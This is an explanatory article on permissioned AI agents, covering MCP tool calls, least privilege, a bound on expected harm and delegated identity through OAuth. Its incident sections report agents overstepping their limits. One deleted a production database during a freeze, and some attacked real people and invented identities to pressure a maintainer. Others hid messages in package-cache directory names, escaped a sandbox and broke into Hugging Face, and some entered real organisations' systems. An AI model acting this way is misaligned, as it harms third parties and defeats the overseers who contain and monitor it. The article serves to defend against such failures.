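# Permissioned tool-using AI agents: scoped identity, capabilities and bounded action

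## How does an AI agent differ from a system that answers questions?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model by itself takes in text and produces text. A tool is a function outside the model that reads, computes or changes something, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a bank transfer. The agent uses its tools to look at data and take actions. After each action, it looks at the result and chooses the next one, until the task ends. Most agents so far write and maintain software, but people also use them for office work, research and moving money.

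Whoever deploys an agent has to decide what it may access and do. A permissioned agent acts under a known identity, holds credentials that cover only some operations, and is subject to checks that can stop an action before it takes effect. The ideas behind these limits come from access control, a branch of computer security that developed around the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s.

Suppose Maria wants to pay a 480-euro invoice that a supplier has emailed her. A system that only answers questions can explain how a transfer works, list the fields she has to fill in and draft a polite note to the supplier, but she has to make the payment herself on her bank's website. An assistant with four tools, `read_mail`, `find_contact`, `pay` and `send_mail`, can handle the whole errand while she does something else. Both systems may use the same model. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026)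 makes the same distinction between a plain language model, which can recommend stocks, and an agent with a trading tool, which can buy them.

### The loop

The model chooses each step, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else in the loop. The harness first puts Maria's request and descriptions of the available tools into the model's context, the text the model works from at each step. Each description gives the tool's name, a line or two on what it does, and a schema that lists its arguments and their types. The model then produces either prose or a structured call, which names one tool and fills in its arguments. If the model produces a call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again on the longer text.

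For Maria's invoice, the model might first call `read_mail` with the supplier's name as the search term. This returns the text of the email, which includes an amount and an account number. Next the model calls `find_contact` and gets the account number that Maria has on file for this supplier. The two numbers agree, so the model calls `pay`, then `send_mail` to send the supplier a short confirmation. Finally, it writes a sentence to Maria with no call in it, and the harness stops. Nobody wrote this sequence down beforehand. A different model, or the same model on another day, might skip the address book and copy the account number straight from the email.

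The harness and the tool need a common format for these messages. Most public tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connector, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Forkast's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* dates the launch to 25 November 2024 and names the Linux Foundation as the current host. The project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it released a new version in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, a program that offers tools is a server, and the part of the harness that connects to it is a client. The client sends a `tools/list` request to get the list of tools and a `tools/call` request to run one.

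The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets the form of both. Written to that form, Maria's payment looks like this (without some metadata that every real request must carry):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay",
    "arguments": {
      "account": "DE89370400440532013000",
      "amount": "480.00",
      "currency": "EUR",
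      "reference": "Invoice 1142"
    }
  }
}
```

The server runs the payment and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Payment accepted: 480.00 EUR, transaction 77120."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The model supplied only the tool's name and the four arguments. The harness wrapped them in the message and matched the reply to the request by its `id`. The context now contains the line about transaction 77120 along with the email and the address-book entry, and the model's next choice depends on all of it.

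The request doesn't show why 480 euros should go to this account or whether Maria asked for the transfer. A credential sent with the request can identify the account to debit, but the email, the comparison of account numbers and Maria's words stay in the harness.

### What changes once the system can act

If a question-answering system gives Maria a wrong account number, she has a chance to notice while she types it, but an agent that passes the same number to `pay` sends the money without giving her that chance. Stein mentions agents in production whose mistakes deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes the damage to tools that let the agents run code and modify databases.

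An agent that retries after an error may repeat an action that has already succeeded. When a tool fails, it can return a result with `isError` set to true and a readable reason, such as a date being in the past. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass such errors to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. This works well for a mistyped date, but it can cause a double payment if the bank carries out a transfer and the confirmation gets lost. The call appears to have failed, so the model calls `pay` again, and the supplier receives 960 euros in total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown among the hard cases for agents.

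What an agent reads can also change what it does. In conventional software, the programmer fixes the order of operations in code, and the data cannot rewrite it. An agent chooses its next operation based on a context that contains Maria's instructions, the supplier's email and earlier results, all as text. This is useful when the email contains the right amount, but it also means that a stranger who can get text into the context may steer what the agent does. Doing this on purpose is called prompt injection. Tool descriptions, which come from whoever runs the server, enter the context in the same way.

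Finally, Maria named only a goal, a paid invoice, and not the operations for reaching it. The agent chooses whether to open one email or search five years of correspondence, and whether to read the attachment on her own machine or upload it to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang point out that different paths to one goal can use different resources and disclose different information, so permission for one path need not cover another. A finished task therefore proves little about how the agent completed it. The agent might pay the invoice on time after copying her whole mailbox to someone else's server.

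Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, contrast this with earlier software agents, which chose from a fixed set of actions in environments their designers had explicitly modelled. A conventional application ties each access decision to a logged-in user and a definite object or transaction. With an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and model-generated arguments come between the person's request and the action. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the tool call is the right thing to examine. They define it to include reads as well as writes, since a read can expose data without changing anything.

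### Autonomy, goal complexity and action space

People often use "autonomous" to cover everything that makes an agent powerful. Stein separates three properties.

Autonomy is the ability to continue without further direction from a person or another system, and it depends on how someone configures the agent. Maria's assistant could ask for approval before each of its four calls or make them all without asking, using the same tools either way. Stein contrasts voice assistants such as Siri, which ask the user for input at most steps, with coding agents such as Claude Code, which a user can set to take many steps from one prompt.

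Goal complexity is the ability to break a high-level objective into steps and pursue it over a long period. This ability comes from the model and its memory. Closing a year's accounts, with hundreds of invoices and some disputes, requires far more of it than paying one invoice.

An agent's tools define its action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. Without `pay`, the assistant can't make a transfer by that route, however well it plans. But a general tool opens many routes at once. An agent that can control a web browser and has Maria's bank login can make the transfer without `pay`. Stein distinguishes narrow tools, which work in a constrained environment such as one company's interface, from general-purpose tools, which give access to unconstrained environments like the open web.

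### What public tools let agents do

Outsiders can't easily see how large agents' action spaces are in practice, because companies rarely publish what their agents do. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied the tools available to agents instead. His March 2026 study covers 177,436 public MCP tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

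He collected candidate servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. He then removed duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars, and entries that were documentation or unrelated code, which left 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted every tool by its direct impact. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse data or concepts, and action tools modify something outside the agent. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools by hand, and they agreed with the model on roughly four in five.

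| Kind of tool | In Maria's example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | `read_mail`, `find_contact` | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | none (a calculator would count) | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | `pay`, `send_mail` | 36.0% | 64.8% |

So developers publish more tools for reading than for acting, but download the acting ones more. The download column covers all sixteen months but is weighted toward the recent ones, because downloads grew so fast. Action tools' monthly share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer.

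Stein describes these shares as usage, which stretches the evidence because he calculated them from downloads. He matched 3,854 of the servers to download records from the two main package registries for JavaScript and Python. A download record shows that someone installed a server, not how often, if ever, an agent called its tools. Stein also counted each install as one use of every tool on the server. If Maria's four tools came in one package, her install would count as two perception uses and two action uses, even if she only ever searched her mail. This rule gives heavy weight to a popular browser package with many separate click-and-type tools.

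Much never appears in the records, including servers that run remotely, copies from private mirrors or caches, and the ready-made connectors inside chat products, which are most likely how someone like Maria would get her tools. Stein suggests that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The skew towards developers looks real but moderate, since software and IT tools make up 90% of the downloads, compared with 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded directly.

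The 27% starting figure is also based on few downloads. Servers were downloaded about 80,000 times in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026, so the figure describes a small group of early adopters. Among servers from registered companies, the action share rose even more steeply, from 21% to 71%. This is weaker confirmation of the overall trend than it seems, because these servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the data.

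The direction of the trend is still probably right, because the trend is large and a misclassification rate of one in five would have to change a great deal over time to produce it. It remains unknown how much agents act, and the popularity of general-purpose tools makes this harder to find out. A record that someone installed a browser tool doesn't show whether the agent read a page or bought something on it.

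The study found that the number of public MCP servers that can execute payments, which are relevant to errands like Maria's, rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, but high-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the rest of the data would predict.

### The older argument over "tool AI"

Before systems that act existed, people already disagreed about whether anyone should build them. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the group assumed a powerful AI would be an agent. He said it could instead be a "tool", a word he used not for the functions described above but for a system that works out which action would best serve some purpose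 and then displays the answer. His example was Google Maps, which computes a route and shows it to a driver, who is free to ignore it. A tool AI might be extremely capable and still leave every action to a person.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would have both a commercial advantage and an advantage in intelligence. Having a person read and carry out each recommendation is slow and costs money, he argued, so those who let the system act directly will tend to outcompete those who don't. He also argued that a system will learn and answer better if it can decide which data to gather, which computations to run and which experiments to try than if it has to take what it is given. In his view, even a system built only to answer questions would improve by acting partly as an agent.

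Later developments have mostly supported Branwen's argument. Chatbots that search the web before answering already run the loop described above, using only perception tools, because this improves their answers. Stein's download figures fit the commercial half of the argument, with the reservations already given. Karnofsky's proposal still applies in a smaller form, because one system can be an agent for some actions and a tool for others. Maria's assistant can read her mail, look up contacts and fill in the transfer by itself, then leave the last click to her. It acts as an agent with the first three tools, but with the fourth it only proposes an action, much as Google Maps proposes a route.

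### The vocabulary of access control

Deciding tool by tool what an assistant may do requires terms that are partly familiar to most readers from everyday computing. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on computers shared by many people, is a standard source for many of these terms.

A *principal* is a person, organisation or program whose authority someone can record, limit and audit. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the unit of accountability. Maria and her firm are both principals, and her assistant can be one too if the systems around it give it its own identity.

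*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, while *authorization* determines whether that principal may do what it asks. Confusing the two is easy and harmful. When the bank has verified that a request comes from Maria's assistant, it still doesn't know whether Maria wanted this payment. As Surapani and colleagues put it, an agent can hold a valid token but lack the delegated authority for the particular request. The 1975 definition of authorizing covered access to information, but for agents it must also cover effects such as a transfer or a sent message.

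A *credential* is the data a service checks before it serves a request, such as a password or an access token, and its *scope* is the set of operations and resources it covers. A tool may appear in the agent's list even if the agent isn't authorized to use it, in which case the service behind the tool may refuse the call. An MCP server can reduce this mismatch by listing only the tools that the caller's credential covers.

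A *permission* is a rule that allows one operation on one resource, such as reading a particular mailbox or sending from a particular address. *Authority* covers all the effects a principal can bring about through its permissions, directly or through others. Suppose Maria withholds `pay` from her assistant but leaves it `send_mail`, and her bookkeeper makes any payment requested from her email address. The assistant has no permission to make payments, but it has the authority to cause one by writing to the bookkeeper, which someone who checks only its list of permissions will miss.

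When Maria hands the errand to the agent, she makes a *grant*, which passes it part of her own authority for a task under stated conditions. Zhou and Zhang add that the organisation's policy limits the grant, so Maria cannot pass on a right to pay that her firm never gave her. An *approval* is a narrower act, in which a person explicitly says yes to one action or to a wider grant.

The classic rule for how large a grant should be is *least privilege*, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protection. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. They gave the example of an airline reservation system, where a reservations clerk can make and cancel bookings for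 people whose names the clerk can supply, but only the staff at the gate can print the list of all passengers on a flight.

The clerk's job is the same every day, so the airline can work out the necessary privileges once. Maria's errand requires access to one email and one address-book entry, a single payment of 480 euros and perhaps a confirmation to the supplier, but that list is certain only after the agent has finished. Before it starts, the necessary privileges depend on which path it will take, and Zhou and Zhang see this as the difficulty of applying least privilege to agents. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules, so that a design that violates one deserves a careful second look. An assistant that holds Maria's full banking login to pay one invoice would violate least privilege and deserve that second look.

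## Why can an agent's permissions matter more than the capability of its model?

Saltzer and Schroeder favoured narrow permissions because they limit the damage from an accident or error. That reason applies to agents too, however good the model is. The model determines how likely each action is, while the permissions determine which effects are possible. Stein similarly says that the tendency to misbehave comes from the model, and that the tools determine whether it leads to harm. He notes that an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but can't act by itself.

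Well-enforced permissions limit how bad the result can be with any model, including models that nobody has built yet. This limit depends heavily on the quality of enforcement, which several incidents in July 2026 tested.

### The bound on harm

Let an *effect* be everything that one run of the agent changes in the world, taken together, so that each run ends in exactly one effect (which may be that nothing changed). Write R for the set of effects that the permissions leave reachable, p(e) for the probability that the model brings about effect e, and d(e) for the damage that e does, counted as zero or more. Then, for one run:

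**expected harm = Σ p(e) × d(e), summed over every effect e in R**

A better model changes p, the probability of each effect, while a tighter permission set removes effects from R, the set of effects the agent can cause. The removed effects add nothing to the expected harm, however likely the model was to cause them. Since the probabilities add up to one, the expected harm can't exceed the largest d(e) in R, which is the harm from the worst effect still permitted. This limit doesn't depend on p, so it is the same for a careful model, a careless one and one that an attacker fully controls.

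Removing a permission can raise the expected loss. When an effect leaves R, its probability moves to the effects that remain, and some of these may be worse. Suppose Maria takes `find_contact` away from her assistant. The assistant can no longer compare the account number in the email with the one on file, so it becomes more likely to pay whatever account the email names. This may raise her expected loss even though her worst case hasn't grown.

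### One model, three grants

Say Maria's account holds 30,000 euros and has no overdraft, and count only money that leaves it wrongly.

With permission to read mail and nothing else, the assistant can't lose any of it, since Maria makes the transfer herself. (The invoice stays unpaid until she acts, and a late fee is a real cost that this count leaves out.)

Under a second grant, the bank accepts payments from the assistant only to this supplier's account, and only until they total 500 euros. At worst, 500 euros goes to the supplier for goods that never arrive, and Maria has to ask a firm she knows for a refund. The limit applies to the total because a limit of 500 euros per transfer would let an agent that keeps retrying send 480 euros again and again until the account was nearly empty.

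With full access to the account, the assistant can send all 30,000 euros to anyone.

We can compare two models, one that fails in 1 errand out of 100 and a stronger one that fails in 1 out of 1,000. These rates are invented. To keep the sums simple, we assume that every failure is as bad as the permissions allow, though real failures would usually be milder.

| Grant | Worst loss | Expected loss per errand, weaker model | Expected loss per errand, stronger model |
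|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail only | 0 euros | 0 euros | 0 euros |
| One supplier, 500 euros in total | 500 euros | 5 euros | 0.50 euros |
| Full account access | 30,000 euros | 300 euros | 30 euros |

The stronger model with full access has six times the expected loss of the weaker model with the capped grant. To match that lower loss, it would have to fail no more than once in 6,000 errands. Using the stronger model also doesn't change any of the worst losses in the table.

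Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that column is relevant because the risk accumulates over many invoices. If Maria's firm pays 200 invoices a year and the failures are independent, the stronger model has about an 18% chance of failing at least once in the year.

Permissions matter even more when there is an attacker, because failure rates from ordinary use don't describe someone who searches for the inputs that cause failures. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) consider a model that guards itself and correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. An attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. They doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a probabilistic component. Forbidding large payments in the prompt, or training the model against them, therefore lowers p but doesn't change R. For the bound to hold,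 ordinary, deterministic software outside the model must enforce the limit, such as the bank's check on the payee and the running total.

### Permission and authority

The list of the agent's permissions isn't enough to find R. An assistant without `pay` can still cause a payment by sending a request from Maria's address, because her bookkeeper pays on any request from it. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* makes the same distinction between permission and authority. In its example, Alice has permission to read a password file and to talk to Bob, who doesn't have permission to read the file. If she sends him copies, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission.

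Miller and Shapiro also show how to put a limit on a program's authority. Their method starts with the arrangement of permissions, meaning who can access what and who can send messages to whom, and follows every path from the program to a resource. If no path exists, the program can't affect the resource. If one exists, the program might be able to affect it, depending on whether the programs along the way cooperate. The method treats every program as hostile, so the limit doesn't depend on how any program behaves. Applied to an agent, it gives the strictest form of the harm bound, because the bound holds whatever model the agent uses.

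Knowing how the people or programs involved will behave can tighten the limit on an agent's authority. If the bookkeeper phones Maria before every payment, the assistant's authority shrinks even though nobody has changed a permission. But this tighter limit holds only if the bookkeeper reliably makes the call. Miller and Shapiro have in mind relying on small programs whose code someone can check, and a language model is poorly suited to that role.

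### Ambient authority

Most programs have far more authority than they need because of the way operating systems start them. A program uses *ambient authority* when it only has to name a resource and an operation, without being given the resource for the task. The system then checks whose account the program runs under. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save to one file. On Windows, Unix or a Macintosh as they describe them, it could also search the player's email for something to sell, and no system rule would stop it.

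They compare two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

In the first command, `cp` receives two file names as text and has to open the files itself. Since the user might have typed any names, `cp` must be able to open every file that the user can. In the second, the user's shell opens the two files and passes the open connections to `cat`, which needs no other access to do the job. In practice `cat` still runs with the user's full authority, but a system could remove that authority and the copy would still succeed.

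An assistant that has Maria's banking login and receives an account number as text works like `cp`. The login has to cover every payment she could make, because the assistant might receive any account number next. An assistant that worked like `cat` would receive the right to pay this one supplier, without a login.

Agents often end up in the first position without anybody choosing it. A coding agent started from a developer's terminal runs under the developer's account and can use the developer's files, saved credentials and command-line programs. If the developer later gains access to another system, the agent can gain it too, without any change to the agent's settings.

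Giving an agent only the permissions it needs takes work, because those permissions change with every request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a browser agent that has to comment on issue 745 in a software project needs write access to one comment box. If the next request is to summarise the issue, it needs only read access. If the agent inherits the user's whole account, the user doesn't have to work out what each request needs.

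### Deleted databases

Some of the best-known accidents caused by inherited authority have involved production databases, which hold customers' live data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent had deleted his production database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and the agent still had the write access to the production database that made the deletion possible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and production databases, which removes that access from an agent doing development work.

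*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a near miss. Three developers on one team had turned off the prompts that made their coding agents ask before running each command, because the prompts interrupted their work. Their machines also held credentials that gave access to production database systems. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a whole table, on production systems. No production data was lost, because both tables were temporary ones that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild.

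The agents could run these commands because they had inherited credentials that allowed them to delete tables, and no check before execution could distinguish a scratch table from a customer table. The agents had done what the developers wanted, and a better model would probably have issued the same commands. Only the model's choice of table prevented a disaster. Salomon and colleagues would make production access read-only by default and require a separate authorisation for each deletion.

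The case is anonymous and comes from a security vendor, Bluebear, which says it isn't evidence of how often such incidents happen. But it illustrates why counting harmful incidents understates the exposure, since a harmless command and a ruinous one can use the same permission.

### When nobody can list the effects

The bound is useful only if someone can work out R. This is easy for `pay` with a fixed payee and a total limit of 500 euros. But nobody can list everything in R for a shell, which runs any command, or a browser, which opens any site. The bound still exists mathematically, but the largest damage in R is unknown and may be enormous.

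When an agent can use a browser, the capability of its model matters a great deal. A weak model might fill in a form wrongly, while a stronger one can open accounts, write software and contact people through the same clicks and keystrokes. The permission is the same, but effects that were practically impossible now have a real chance of happening. Restricting the clicks themselves helps little. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a rule at that level is brittle because a click has no fixed meaning. A click might post a comment or delete the project.

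In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a hacking exercise in simulated networks, and had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download the software they needed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs used this access to go beyond the exercise, taking 19 separate actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

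Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions across its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI reported none in the remaining 44 runs, by five other models. All the models had internet access. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

These counts can't establish a rate for each model. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible in some runs. AISI had also arranged for the developers' safety filters to be off. But a single broad permission that had seemed tolerable for years led to attacks on strangers once certain models had it. Permission to use "the internet" barely limits an agent, and whoever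 grants it has to reconsider it with every new model.

### When harmless permissions combine

An agent that can both read and send mail can forward its user's whole mailbox to a stranger. It couldn't do this with only one of those permissions, because it would lack either the mail or a way to send it. Someone who reviews the permissions one at a time may well approve both.

Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose an assistant in sales may edit the firm's address book, while another in finance reads it and pays suppliers. The sales assistant has no permission to pay anyone, but it can change the account number that the finance assistant will use. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such pairs before anything goes wrong. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read, or if the two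 can exchange messages. The permissions involved must also span a large enough distance within the organisation.

Parisel measures the distance between two resources by the smallest unit that contains both. The distance is 1/2 if only the whole company contains both and 1/8 if they share a department, and each further level down divides it by four. For sensitive resources, it is then multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. The address book belongs to sales and the payment ledger to finance, so they are at least 1/2 apart. Two resources in the same department are at most 1/4 apart, even with the highest factor. If the firm sets its threshold at 0.4, the method excludes pairs within a department and draws an arrow from the sales assistant to the finance assistant. The sales assistant's "effective autonomy" then includes the payments.

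Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company, with no measurements from a real one. An arrow shows only that influence is possible, so a large firm might get many arrows where no influence occurs. Still, the method is better than a list for working out a permission's overall effect.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation used their permissions for installing software packages to send each other messages. OpenAI was running the agents on hacking tasks in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep each agent apart from the others and from the internet, but the agents could install packages from a shared internal service. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough for an agent to create directories in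 the service's cache, where other agents could see them. Agents put messages in the directory names. Roughly 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Permission to install a package is largely harmless for an agent working alone, but it allowed hundreds of agents on the same service to organise. METR reports that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. An estimate of R for one agent would therefore have missed effects that were reachable only because the other agents were there.

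### When the boundary fails

The agents had no internet access, and the message board alone didn't give them any. The package service had access so that it could download packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's servers. The model mainly responsible was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally and ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand.

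These agents' permissions didn't allow them to run code on Hugging Face's servers, but the model's skill at finding flaws made it possible. One can reply that the claim that permissions limit harm assumes good enforcement, and that enforcement here was bad. But if every breach counts as proof of bad enforcement, no evidence could count against the claim. Whether a boundary is good enough depends partly on the model it contains. A sandbox that contained every model up to last year may fail against the next one, even with the same permission settings.

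This weakens the claim more for some systems than for others. Miller and Shapiro observe that the number of bugs tends to grow with the size of the code. A package service is a large program that accepts many kinds of request, and the code that handles any of them may have a flaw. A bank that compares a payee and a running total with two stored values gives an agent much less code to exploit, though the software around that comparison can have flaws too.

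People can also believe a boundary exists when it does not. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking evaluations and found six in which its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the six runs to a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The prompt said that the models had no internet access, but the machines were online and, as with Lemkin's freeze, no software enforced the stated limit. The models needed no unknown flaws to get out, and they entered the organisations by basic means such as weak passwords.

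Once the path to the outside world was open, only the model's behaviour could keep the exercise contained, and the three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility, then returned to the view that everything was simulated. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic says this may be a sign that newer models respond better, but cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

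Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating these cases as one. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he says that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's were online by accident, and AISI's were online by design. In his view, nobody was monitoring any of them properly. The distinction matters for the harm bound because OpenAI's enforcement failed, Anthropic was wrong about which permissions its agents had, and AISI knew its agents' permissions but misjudged what a newer model would do with them.

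### Which of the two decides

Experts who looked at the same incidents disagreed about what the main problem was. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that people had asked these systems to hack, and the systems did. She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research group Apollo Research, pointed to the models, which repeatedly used methods their operators hadn't authorised. He takes the recurrence across several companies as a sign that the behaviour is hard to remove.

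Mitchell's emphasis on access fits the Anthropic incidents best, because closing the connection would have prevented all three, whichever of the models was used. Hobbhahn's emphasis fits AISI's runs better, because access was the same but conduct differed. OpenAI's own follow-up gives some support to both. It found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. So p can change greatly without a change of model, but with tens of thousands of agents, as in that evaluation, even a very low rate can produce a breach.

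Permissions matter more than the model's capability when someone can list the effects they allow, including effects the agent causes through other people and programs, and when the limit covers the total effect of many actions. Software outside the model must also enforce the limit, and it must be simple enough that the model is unlikely to find a way around it. Maria's grant of 500 euros for one supplier comes close to meeting these conditions. Even a bad model can't cost her much under that grant, so a better one mainly saves her trouble.

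A model's capability matters more than its permissions where a tool is general, where many agents share a system, or where the permission boundary is complicated enough to contain flaws that a more capable model could find. It also matters more when the task itself is dangerous. If Maria's firm owes 200,000 euros for a machine, any permission that lets the assistant pay the invoice also lets it lose 200,000 euros, for instance by paying for a machine that was never delivered. A fixed payee and a cap limit the loss to that sum, but the model, or a person who checks first, still has to judge whether the payment should go out.

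## Whose identity does an agent use when it acts for someone?

Maria can pay anyone from her account, but under the capped grant her assistant can pay only one supplier, up to 500 euros in total. The bank can enforce these limits only if it can tell the assistant's requests from Maria's, which depends on the identity the assistant uses to connect. The assistant can log in as Maria, use its own account, or present a credential that names both of them.

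### Borrowed, own and delegated identity

An agent that uses its user's login *impersonates* the user. Maria might give the assistant her password, or let it work in a browser where she has already logged in. The bank then treats the assistant's actions as Maria's, and the assistant can do whatever she can do on the bank's website. If 480 euros goes to the wrong account, the log lists Maria as the payer whether she or the assistant chose the account number. To cut the assistant off, she has to change her password and end her open sessions, which also logs out her phone and any other program that uses the same login.

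Impersonation is common because it needs no cooperation from the service. Services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. Browser agents are the hardest case because they click the same buttons as a person and bypass the programming interfaces where services apply finer access controls.

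The assistant can instead have a *service account*, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The bank sees `invoice-assistant` and allows the actions Maria's firm has permitted for that account. The firm can keep those permissions narrow and close the account without affecting anyone's login. But if Maria and three colleagues share the assistant, the bank can't tell from its log which of them requested a payment, and closing the account stops the assistant for all four. A service account suits work that no particular person requests, such as matching payments to invoices every night.

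With a *delegated identity*, the assistant presents a credential that names Maria as the person it acts for and the assistant as the one acting. The bank can apply rules to either. Maria can cancel this grant without affecting her own login or her colleagues' grants.

| | Borrowed login | Service account | Delegated identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the bank sees | Maria | The assistant | The assistant, acting for Maria |
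| What the agent can reach | Everything Maria can | Whatever the firm assigned to the account | What Maria may do and has passed on, within the assistant's own limits |
| What the log proves | Someone used Maria's login | The assistant acted, for an unknown person | The assistant acted under a grant from Maria |
| How to withdraw access | Change Maria's password and end her sessions | Close the account for everyone | Cancel Maria's grant, or disable the assistant |

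Even a log that lists both Maria and the assistant proves only that the bank accepted a credential with both names in it. A thief who copies the credential may appear under the same two names.

### Access without a password

Delegated identity builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application limited access to an account at another service without handing over the password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a traveller who lets an online calendar read her itinerary from an airline. If Maria's bank supports OAuth, she can connect her assistant in much the same way:

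1. The assistant's software opens the bank's login page in Maria's browser and passes along its own identifier and the access it wants, such as making payments.
2. Maria logs in on the bank's page, so the assistant never receives her password.
3. The bank shows her what the assistant has asked for, and she agrees or refuses.
4. If she agrees, the bank sends her browser back with a one-time code, which the assistant's software exchanges for an access token.
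5. The software sends the token with each request until the token expires or the bank cancels it.

An attacker who intercepts the code in step 4 could try to exchange it before the software does. To prevent this, the software now typically creates a new secret, sends a hash of it (a scrambled form that can't practically be reversed) in step 1, and reveals the secret in step 4. The code can't be exchanged without the secret.

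OAuth was designed to let access continue while the user is away, which suits an agent that pays an invoice overnight. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds an *ID token*, which carries information about who the user is.

The assistant's identifier in step 1 may not show who is responsible for the assistant. MCP adopted a shortcut so that any agent could connect to any server. South warns that this shortcut let a program register itself and receive an identifier with no link to a developer or company. Investigators might then be able to tell from a log exactly which agent acted, but not whom to hold responsible for it. One proposed remedy is to use a web address as the identifier and have the program's maker publish the program's details there, which at least ties the program to whoever controls the address.

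### A token that names two parties

MCP uses OAuth between the agent's software and the server that offers the tools. South notes that MCP doesn't yet fully standardise how that server identifies itself to the service behind a tool. If the server behind `pay` kept Maria's banking password, it would impersonate her. If it used one master key for all its customers, the bank couldn't tell those customers apart.

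*Token exchange*, an extension of OAuth from 2020, offers another way. The software sends an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, one token that represents Maria and another that proves the assistant's identity. The authorization server checks both, checks whether this agent may act for her, and issues a new token for the service that will carry out the payment. Its contents might look like this:

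```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" },
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1791374400,
  "exp": 1791374700
}
```

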